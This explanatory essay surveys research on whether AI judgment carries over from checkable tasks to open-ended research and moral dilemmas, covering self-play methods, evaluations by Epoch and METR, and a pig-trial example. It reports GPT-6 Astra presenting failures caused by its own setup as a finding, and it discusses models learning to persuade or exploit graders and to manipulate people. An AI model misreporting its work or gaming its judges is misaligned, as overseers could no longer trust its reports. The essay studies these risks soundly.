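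Carlsmith proposes automating empirical alignment research first. AI systems would run many experiments on oversight methods, and people would use the best methods to evaluate conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that AI systems could reach the level of top human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances. The plan still depends on the oversight methods carrying over to conceptual work, because the experiments would mostly test them on questions with known answers.

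### Training for truth-seeking

*Training AI to do alignment research*, a 2025 forum post by a writer using the name joshc, proposes a way to train models on questions that the graders can't answer. It responds to the worry that a model trained on people's approval will only repeat their mistakes. The proposal works as follows:

1. Developers give AI agents research questions on which the graders have no prior view. How student loan policies affect university enrolment would be suitable, but whether to outlaw guns would not.
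2. Graders score how well each agent responds to evidence and whether it identifies the important uncertainties.
3. Developers train several agents in this way, under slightly different conditions.
4. To test the agents, developers keep everything after a certain date, such as 2020, out of the training data. They check whether the agents can forecast later events and rediscover important results.
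5. Developers then ask the agents questions such as whether to release a new model. The agents research and debate the question at length and give a combined answer.

Graders need to recognise good methods but not know the right conclusions, so the agents could end up with more accurate beliefs than the graders. This only works if the agents are not seriously misaligned at the start and do not become so as their research gets harder. joshc acknowledges that training might instead teach the agents to make their reasoning look good to people, which could earn the same reward. He thinks developers must first do separate research to rule this out.

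One commenter objected that training that rewards looking well-intentioned will make every agent look well-intentioned, even though many might have unstable or confused goals without deliberately scheming. joshc replied that people are like this too, and that human institutions tend to correct their failures over time. The commenter answered that we have long experience of how people's goals change but almost none of how an AI system's goals might.

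A commenter also argued that an agent could tell original research from work that people know how to grade, unless developers withheld so much knowledge from it that it became less useful. This is a serious problem for the proposed test, because an agent that passes on questions with known answers might behave differently on a question about releasing a new model.

### Transfer in controlled experiments

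There is good evidence that skills transfer between tasks with checkable answers. *Absolute Zero* trained a model only on code, and the model greatly improved at mathematics. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained language models by having them play simple zero-sum games against themselves, including a three-card version of poker, and the models then did better on tests of mathematics and general reasoning. But these tests had right answers, so they don't show whether a model's judgment also improves on open-ended questions.

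In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured transfer to open-ended conversation. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each. Some copies were trained on questions with known answers, either in mathematics or across many subjects. Another was trained on ordinary chat requests, and a reward model trained on human preferences scored its responses. To test conversation, they measured how often a judge model preferred the trained model's response to another model's.

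| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Science (GPQA) | Conversation (AlpacaEval) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 43.4% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| RLVR on mathematics | 79.8% | 43.4% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| RLVR on many subjects | 77.6% | 38.9% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Reward model on chat | 79.2% | 49.0% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Practising mathematics improved the model's AlpacaEval score by 45 percent as much as chat training did, and its Arena-Hard score by 71 percent as much. Imitating worked solutions hardly helped with conversation, so the benefit seems to have come from practice. The benefit then levelled off, and another model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions scored only 30.3 percent on AlpacaEval.

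Transfer to science was less clear. RLVR on mathematics left the GPQA score unchanged, and RLVR on many subjects lowered it. Chat training raised the score by 5.6 points, but this gain disappeared when Yin and colleagues used smaller reward models.

Chat training improved mathematics almost as much as RLVR did, although the reward model was never given a correct answer. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may already have learned to recognise correct reasoning. A more optimistic interpretation is that human approval could teach a model to reason well. However, the runs lasted only 60 rounds of updates, so they don't show whether the model would eventually have learned to exploit the reward model.

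A more basic limitation of the conversation scores is that they measure what a judge prefers. A second judge ranked the three trained models it scored in much the same order, but both judges could prefer a response that sounds better and is no more accurate. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) turns open-ended tasks into multiple-choice questions so that a program can check the model's choice. This makes scoring reliable, but someone still has to decide which option is best.

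### Judgment in real research work

The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own work, using the standards it applies to employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes the November 2026 round, in which none of six models met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. This preference is especially bad for self-play with a model as judge, because training would reinforce whatever the model already does.

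GPT-6.2 Astra met 65 percent of Epoch's criteria, 17 points less than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Models with about equal benchmark scores can therefore differ a lot in how well they do research. The result doesn't show that practice on checkable tasks fails to transfer, because we can't tell from benchmark scores how each company trained its model.

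*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports an example of poor judgment from an earlier round. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with too low a limit on how much the tested models could write, so 22 percent of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. GPT-6 Astra could run the experiment but did not check whether its own setup had caused the result.

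The evaluation nonprofit METR also tested tasks that require judgment in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results matter for alignment because designing evaluations may be the main bottleneck once agents can optimise a score.

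In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics. In blind comparisons, human and AI graders judged the proposals against condensed versions of published papers by Jim Snyder, a leading political scientist. The graders preferred GPT-4's research designs to Snyder's only 9 percent of the time, but they consistently preferred the newest models' designs. Most models still did worse than Snyder at choosing an important question.

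The human graders didn't consistently agree about which questions were better, so Hall and Myers consider two explanations. Models may lack a sense of what matters in political science, or the quality of a question may be too poorly defined for anyone to aim at. If the second is right, better transfer wouldn't help much, because there would be no agreed skill to transfer. The comparison of designs also favours the models somewhat, since they only had to propose studies, whereas Snyder had to carry his out.

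### Why models lag, and whether the lag is shrinking

The usual explanation for the lag fits verifier's law. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a research direction. A commenter on joshc's post made the related argument that AI progress has depended on frequent feedback during a task, so models will need a lot of data to learn long tasks that lack it.

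A missing verifier can't explain every failure, however. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The agents could run experiments and measure their progress, and used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, but they still struggled to find a new idea. Their best efforts achieved 15 percent of the published method's gain. Carlsmith mentions two other possible obstacles: a shortage of examples and experts in a young field like alignment, and the practical work of adapting models to each task.

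Sceptics can point to a growing gap between benchmarks and ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models complete inside OpenAI and Google with estimates based on benchmark scores. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the benchmark-based estimate is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure grew from June to October 2026, but much more slowly than forecast. The comparison shows that benchmarks exaggerate progress in real work, but it doesn't isolate judgment, since real work also has unclear instructions and depends on knowledge that only colleagues have.

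Optimists can point to rapid improvement on some of the same hard-to-check tasks. Research designs went from clearly worse than Snyder's to better within about three years. In Epoch's October round, Claude Fable 5.1 met 65 percent of the criteria. A month later, Fable 5.2 met about 82 percent, although the two rounds may not be exactly comparable. OpenAI's leading model scored 65 percent in both rounds. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try.

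Carlsmith gives a reason to expect more of this. Companies have a strong commercial incentive to learn how to evaluate open-ended work, because they need to do so to automate biology, product design and their own AI research. He warns that they might learn this too late to help with alignment, or only to a standard that suits lower-stakes work.

The evidence so far suggests that models are improving at hard-to-check work, but on some measures more slowly than at checkable work. Nobody knows how much of this improvement transfers from checkable tasks. AI companies also train their models on human preferences and model judgments, so a model's improvement at designing research, for example, may owe little to practice with code and mathematics.

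### Separating better judgment from more persuasive output

Graders' approval can't distinguish a model that has become more accurate from one that has become more convincing. Let $p$ again be the share of correct answers, and $t$ and $f$ the rates at which graders accept correct and wrong ones. The overall approval rate is

$$pt + (1-p)f$$

Suppose a model is right half the time, and graders accept 80 percent of its correct answers and 40 percent of its wrong ones. They therefore accept 60 percent of its answers overall, and after training this rises to 75 percent. The model may now be right 87.5 percent of the time, with the graders as reliable as before, or it may still be right half the time, with graders now accepting 70 percent of its wrong answers. The share of accepted answers that are correct rises from 67 to 93 percent in the first case and falls to 53 percent in the second.

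An experiment could distinguish these cases with questions whose answers the experimenters know but the graders and models don't, such as the results of unpublished studies. The experimenters would train one copy of a model only on checkable tasks, train another with joshc's truth-seeking method, and leave a third unchanged. They would then test all three on fields absent from this training. Graders would accept or reject each answer before learning the result. A rise in $p$ would show better judgment, and a rise in $f$ would show that graders had become easier to fool.

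The experimenters could also tell each copy to argue for an assigned wrong answer. If graders accepted more wrong answers from a trained copy than from the untrained one, training would have made the model more persuasive. A model could improve in both ways at once, so the experiment would need both tests. The experimenters should also repeat the tests after longer training, because models often take time to learn to exploit a judge.

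Experimenters could measure how quickly the benefit fades by moving the test questions further from the training tasks. They might train on code, then test on machine learning experiments, biology and economics, in that order. A gain that stayed large across all three would be much better evidence for transfer than a higher score on another mathematics test.

Nobody could run this experiment directly on conceptual questions, because the experimenters would have no answers to withhold. The closest substitute may be to use questions that were once purely conceptual and later became testable. Carlsmith notes that this has happened with some early arguments about deceptive AI systems. Experimenters could ask a model trained without the later results to judge the original arguments, though there are few such cases and it would be hard to keep the results out of the training data.

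## Do value judgments have anything to check against?

Value judgments seem to be the hardest case for self-play, because an experimenter has no answer to withhold from the graders. But a practical dilemma usually combines a question of value with several other questions, some of which have good verifiers.

### One dilemma in four parts

Suppose a hospital asks an AI adviser whether to test a new artificial heart valve on 40 pigs before trying it in patients. The researchers would kill the pigs afterwards. A good answer depends on what would happen, what the people affected think, whether the verdict is consistent with verdicts in other cases, and what is right given all of that.

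Predicting the consequences is a forecasting problem. Records of past valves show how often pig trials revealed defects that would have harmed patients, and a proper scoring rule can reward the adviser for honest probabilities. However, the hospital will see only the outcome of the option it chooses. Researchers can also measure signs of distress in the pigs, such as stress hormones, but not what the distress feels like.

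The hospital can check predictions of patients' and staff's views by asking them, but nobody can ask the pigs, which have the most to lose. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a test of two older models on 60 situations that 940 people had rated. The models' predictions correlated highly with the average human ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. Because averages hide disagreement, *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compares the distribution of human verdicts with that of models' verdicts on 1,618 real dilemmas from an online advice forum.

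Some consistency checks are mechanical. A verdict shouldn't depend on the options' labels, but Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' answers. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (2026) reports that two small models rated an act's wrongness differently depending on who was asking. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests transitivity. A model that ranks honesty above loyalty, and loyalty above comfort, should also rank honesty above comfort.

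Other consistency checks need judgment. An adviser that approves of killing pigs for bacon but not for heart valves looks inconsistent, unless the two cases differ in a morally relevant way. A program can't decide which differences are relevant.

Proofs can reveal conflicts between general principles. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that several plausible principles about the size and welfare of populations cannot all be true. *Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing*, a forum post, describes three sessions in which Claude looked for new results of this kind. One proof extended Arrhenius's result to people who are unsure which moral theory is correct. A proof checker could verify such work, but according to the post, it is hard to judge which proofs are interesting, a problem that self-play in Lean also has. A proof that principles conflict also doesn't show which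 one to give up.

Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, uses medical experiments on pigs as an example of a question that may have no single correct answer. Two advisers could agree on every fact, predict everyone's opinion perfectly and hold consistent views, yet still disagree about such an experiment because one gives more weight to a pig's life.

### What would "better than humans" mean?

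Moral realists believe that some acts are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, an adviser is superhuman if it answers moral questions correctly more often than people do. Ground truth would exist, but nobody can observe it directly the way they can observe the result of a chess game.

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog gives 60 percent odds that the world could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. People seem to know many things they can't verify, such as that the universe is more than five minutes old, and evolution never selected them for philosophical skill, so general reasoning ability might be enough to find those answers. But the writer acknowledges that reasoning may only make beliefs more consistent, in which case an AI adviser that started with the wrong intuitions could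 end up with a consistent set of wrong beliefs.

Other views make ethics depend on human attitudes. In one version, the right verdict is what people would conclude under ideal conditions, with full information and plenty of time to think. An adviser would then be superhuman if it predicted this conclusion better than people can. Bentham's Bulldog argues that AI could find such facts more easily, because what people would care about in other circumstances is verifiable.

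It seems too optimistic to expect that value judgments can be checked against what people would conclude under ideal conditions. Researchers can ask people again after a week of studying how pigs think, but not after a thousand years. Choosing the ideal conditions is also partly a value judgment, such as whether they should include a visit to a slaughterhouse. If different people would reach different conclusions, an adviser could be superhuman by one group's standards and poor by another's.

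People on both sides can use reflective equilibrium, a method that the philosopher John Rawls named. As Carlsmith describes it, philosophers test general principles against their intuitions about particular cases, and revise either one until they fit together. Someone might begin with the principle that causing suffering is acceptable if it prevents greater suffering. They notice that this would permit experiments on unwilling people, so they add a principle about consent, and then have to explain why it doesn't matter that the pigs haven't consented.

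A model could be superhuman at this method, considering far more cases and noticing more conflicts, and might still reach different conclusions from people who had used it equally well. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, suspects that the way people extend their moral concepts is partly specific to humans. Teaching a model to extend them the same way might then be more like bringing someone up in a culture than teaching mathematics. A model that reflected only with copies of itself could settle on views that people find alien, much as self-play agents in Diplomacy and Hanabi settled on conventions that outsiders didn't share.

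### Dai's worry about philosophical progress

Even if moral questions have right answers, developers would need to know when a model had found them. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, has long argued that nobody knows how to tell. In mathematics, a proof can settle a dispute, but in philosophy there may always be another counterargument. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (Dai, 2019) compares philosophy to a computer that can keep revising its output. If the computer solves a problem, it eventually stops making changes, but an observer never knows whether the current answer is the final one.

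Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three activities: proposing arguments, evaluating them, and changing how one does both in response to earlier arguments. A developer might train a model to imitate the evaluation and then search for the arguments the model rates highest, which is roughly what self-play with a judge would do. Dai objects that this leaves out the other two activities, which would be very hard to learn from data. There are few examples of people inventing important new arguments, and nobody can observe the mental changes that make a philosopher see an old argument differently.

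A commenter suggested building increasingly good models of philosophical reasoning, and trusting them once they agreed with one another and with human reasoning that they had not been trained on. Dai replied that the models might fail on entire classes of problems that nobody had thought to test. More recently, in an interview for Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, he discussed whether AI systems' wisdom will inevitably lag behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science.

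According to *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026), the philosopher Timothy Williamson, by contrast, regards philosophy as one science among others, which advances through many small contributions. If he is right, AI systems that can automate the other sciences should also be able to automate philosophy. The post considers Dai's view more likely. A commenter asked why, if philosophy is just another science, it has nothing like the formal theories of mathematical proof and of learning from evidence.

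A third possibility is that there is no correct way to do philosophy, just as there may be no correct preferences. A commenter on Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) suggested this, and Dai agreed it was possible. If so, developers wouldn't need to worry about hidden errors, but they would also lack a ground truth for calling a model superhuman.

### Substitutes for ground truth

If developers rewarded a model when a panel of ethicists approved of its answers, the model might learn which opinions the panel shares and avoid challenging them. Forethought's *Should we hand off the most important*, a podcast episode summary, raises the concern that selecting against moral conclusions that seem weird to people could lock in something mediocre.

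Bentham's Bulldog suggests a panel that scores the quality of reasoning instead of the conclusion, as the graders in joshc's proposal do. Philosophers would train models that reason better than they do, those models would grade the next generation, and so on. This depends on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. But errors could accumulate. If each generation kept 95 percent of the previous one's accuracy as a grader, only about 60 percent would remain after ten generations. Forethought's Fin Moorhouse also doubts that repeated self-evaluation would work well enough.

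Another substitute is a prediction of what people would think after reflection. Researchers could ask people about the pig trial, give them a day of reading and discussion, and ask them again. They could then check a model's predictions against the second answers, at least for one day of reflection. But if the model also chose the reading, it could steer people towards the answers it had predicted.

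Written principles make the standard explicit. Anthropic introduced this approach in 2022 as Constitutional AI, which had two stages:

1. A model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer using a principle from a written list, and revised it. Training then taught the model to give the revised answer directly.
2. A model compared pairs of answers using the principles. Its choices trained a reward model, which scored further answers during reinforcement learning.

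People wrote the principles but didn't have to label individual answers as harmful or harmless. Anthropic still uses a constitution, but the version it published in January 2026 is much longer and mostly explains the reasons behind its values, with only a few fixed rules.

A model can apply written principles to any number of answers, but it still has to interpret them. "Avoid needless suffering" doesn't settle the pig trial, because people disagree about what counts as needless. A model trained against another model's interpretation could learn to describe every experiment as necessary, if that other model usually accepted the claim. More detailed principles would make this harder, but someone would have to decide what to put in them.

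Debate would help if the disagreement were about a fact, such as how often pig trials have missed dangerous defects, but the judge would have nothing to look up if it were about whether a pig's life matters more than a few extra months for a patient. Dai also suggests that no fixed number of rounds may be enough to settle every philosophical question.

A proposal by Carl Shulman, described by Bentham's Bulldog, would choose which AI systems to trust on moral questions without scoring their moral answers. Developers would build several superintelligent systems that reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition, and trust the ones that did best at mathematics, science and forecasting. However, two systems could forecast equally well but have different intuitions about animals, and their forecasting scores wouldn't show which one to trust.

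### Self-play on open-ended requests

Two research groups have tried self-play on general requests that have no answer key. In Language Self-Play, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, had a 3-billion-parameter model act as both proposer and solver. If $R(q,a)$ is the score for an answer $a$ to a request $q$, the game is

$$\min_{\text{proposer}}\;\max_{\text{solver}}\;\mathbb{E}[R(q,a)]$$

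The proposer looks for requests that the solver answers badly. Training uses no outside requests, but it still depends on a judge, the reward model that supplies the scores.

Training sometimes degenerated. With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, even when code was clearly unhelpful. Kuba and colleagues then added a second score by having the original model rate each exchange on seven criteria, including whether the request was clear and whether the user would like the answer's style. They report that with this score, training could continue "effectively, indefinitely".

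None of the seven criteria directly measures whether the answer is true. One of the paper's sample answers, about building a submarine, gives the pressure 100 metres under water as about 1,000 times that at sea level, when it is actually about 11 times.

Kuba and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each trained model's answers with the original model's on AlpacaEval. The original model would win a third of such comparisons against itself, because many are ties. The self-play model won 40.6 percent, about the same as the 40.9 percent for a model trained on existing requests. Applying self-play to that model raised its win rate to 43.1 percent, though its answers got worse on one collection of typical chatbot questions. Kuba and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model's judgment limits how much the method can improve a model.

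Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, removed the judge from training. Their proposer writes a request $q$ and a short hint $h$. A second model, the generator, answers the request with and without the hint. The proposer's main reward is the average amount by which the hint makes the original answer less likely:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[\log \pi(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}) - \log \pi(a_t \mid q, h, a_{<t})\bigr]$$

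Here, $a_1$ to $a_T$ are the tokens of the answer written without the hint, and π is the probability that the generator assigns to each one. If the hint lowers every token's probability from 50 to 40 percent, δ is about 0.22. Training then teaches the generator to prefer the answer it wrote with the hint, so that it can write similar answers without a hint.

After two rounds, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's AlpacaEval score rose from 24.1 to 27.9 percent. A Qwen model's AlpacaEval score fell from 8.9 to 8.5 percent, but its score on a mathematics competition rose from 7.2 to 12.4 percent. Huang and colleagues ran these tests themselves, and a larger Qwen model still judged whether conversation had improved.

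The reward δ measures how much a hint changes an answer, not whether the answer improves. In the pig case, the hints "remember that pigs can suffer" and "remember that patients are dying" could earn the same reward while pushing the generator towards opposite verdicts. Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simplified version of the method, but only if hinted answers are reliably better than unhinted ones. That is plausible in mathematics, where a hint can supply a missing step, but in ethics someone would first have to know which answer was better. The proposer's instructions list ethics as a possible topic, but none of the benchmarks tested ethical judgment.

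### Moral advice from models and ethicists

People often rate models' moral advice at least as highly as human advice. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations without knowing whether a person or GPT-4 had written them. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations higher. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to the study, attributes the higher ratings to style and notes that the human answers came from undergraduates.

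The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist, is a stronger human baseline. *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023) compared his advice with GPT-4's. The raters were people recruited online, business students, and a panel of academics and clergy. The abstract, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *GPT as ethical advisor* (2024), reports no significant difference in how valuable they found the advice. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* describes a pilot study that used 20 of Appiah's dilemmas and gave GPT-4 a sample of his writing to reduce the effect of differences in style.

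In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) report that Americans rated advice from a later model, GPT-4o, as slightly more moral and trustworthy than Appiah's. According to The Decoder, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas, and the two differed significantly on every quality except nuance.

Models also do well at finding alternatives to a two-way choice. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), raters compared suggestions from people and three models. Human-written compromises won 29.3 percent of their overall comparisons, and human reframings of the dilemma won 23.7 percent. The human reframings did better on feasibility, winning 43.0 percent.

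These ratings show that people like the models' advice, but they are weak evidence that the advice is right. The raters never learned what happened to anyone who followed it. They may also have preferred advice that matched their existing opinions, in which case they would rate an ethicist lower for giving correct but unwelcome advice.

Ratings also depend on things other than the argument. *A moral Turing test* reports that people agreed more with moral justifications they believed a human had written, regardless of who wrote them. Scientific American reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus urged caution about such studies because the dilemmas are so difficult.

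A written dilemma also tells the adviser which facts matter. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) investigates whether this affects assessments of models' moral competence. Its new scenarios test whether a model notices what is morally relevant. In the hospital, a good adviser might need to ask whether a computer simulation could replace some of the pigs, even if nobody had mentioned it. Ratings of answers to a dilemma that already identifies the relevant facts wouldn't measure that skill.

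### How the parts of the dilemma score on the four conditions

| Part of the pig dilemma | Rests on ground truth | Holds up under optimisation | Scores unlimited new tasks | Measures what is wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What would happen | Yes, for the option chosen | Yes, if no answers leak | No, because outcomes take time | Accurate forecasts, but not which outcomes matter most |
| What affected people would say | Yes, for those who can answer | Yes, unless the adviser can influence them | No, because surveys take people's time | People's opinions, which may be mistaken |
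| Consistency with other judgments | Only for clear contradictions | No, because a bad rule can be consistent | Yes, for mechanical checks | Absence of contradictions |
| What is right | Disputed | No substitute has shown that it does | Only with a substitute, such as a judge | Whatever the substitute measures |

Carlsmith argues that AI systems can often be safe without getting questions like the pig trial right. It doesn't take sophisticated philosophy to recognise that a model shouldn't kill people or lie about its motives, and a well-behaved model that is unsure about a harder case can often ask. He sees manipulation as an important exception. Advanced AI systems will constantly choose what to tell the people who work with them, and it can be hard to say when legitimate persuasion becomes manipulation. Asking people whether they approve is not a reliable check, because successful manipulation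 could also change their answer.
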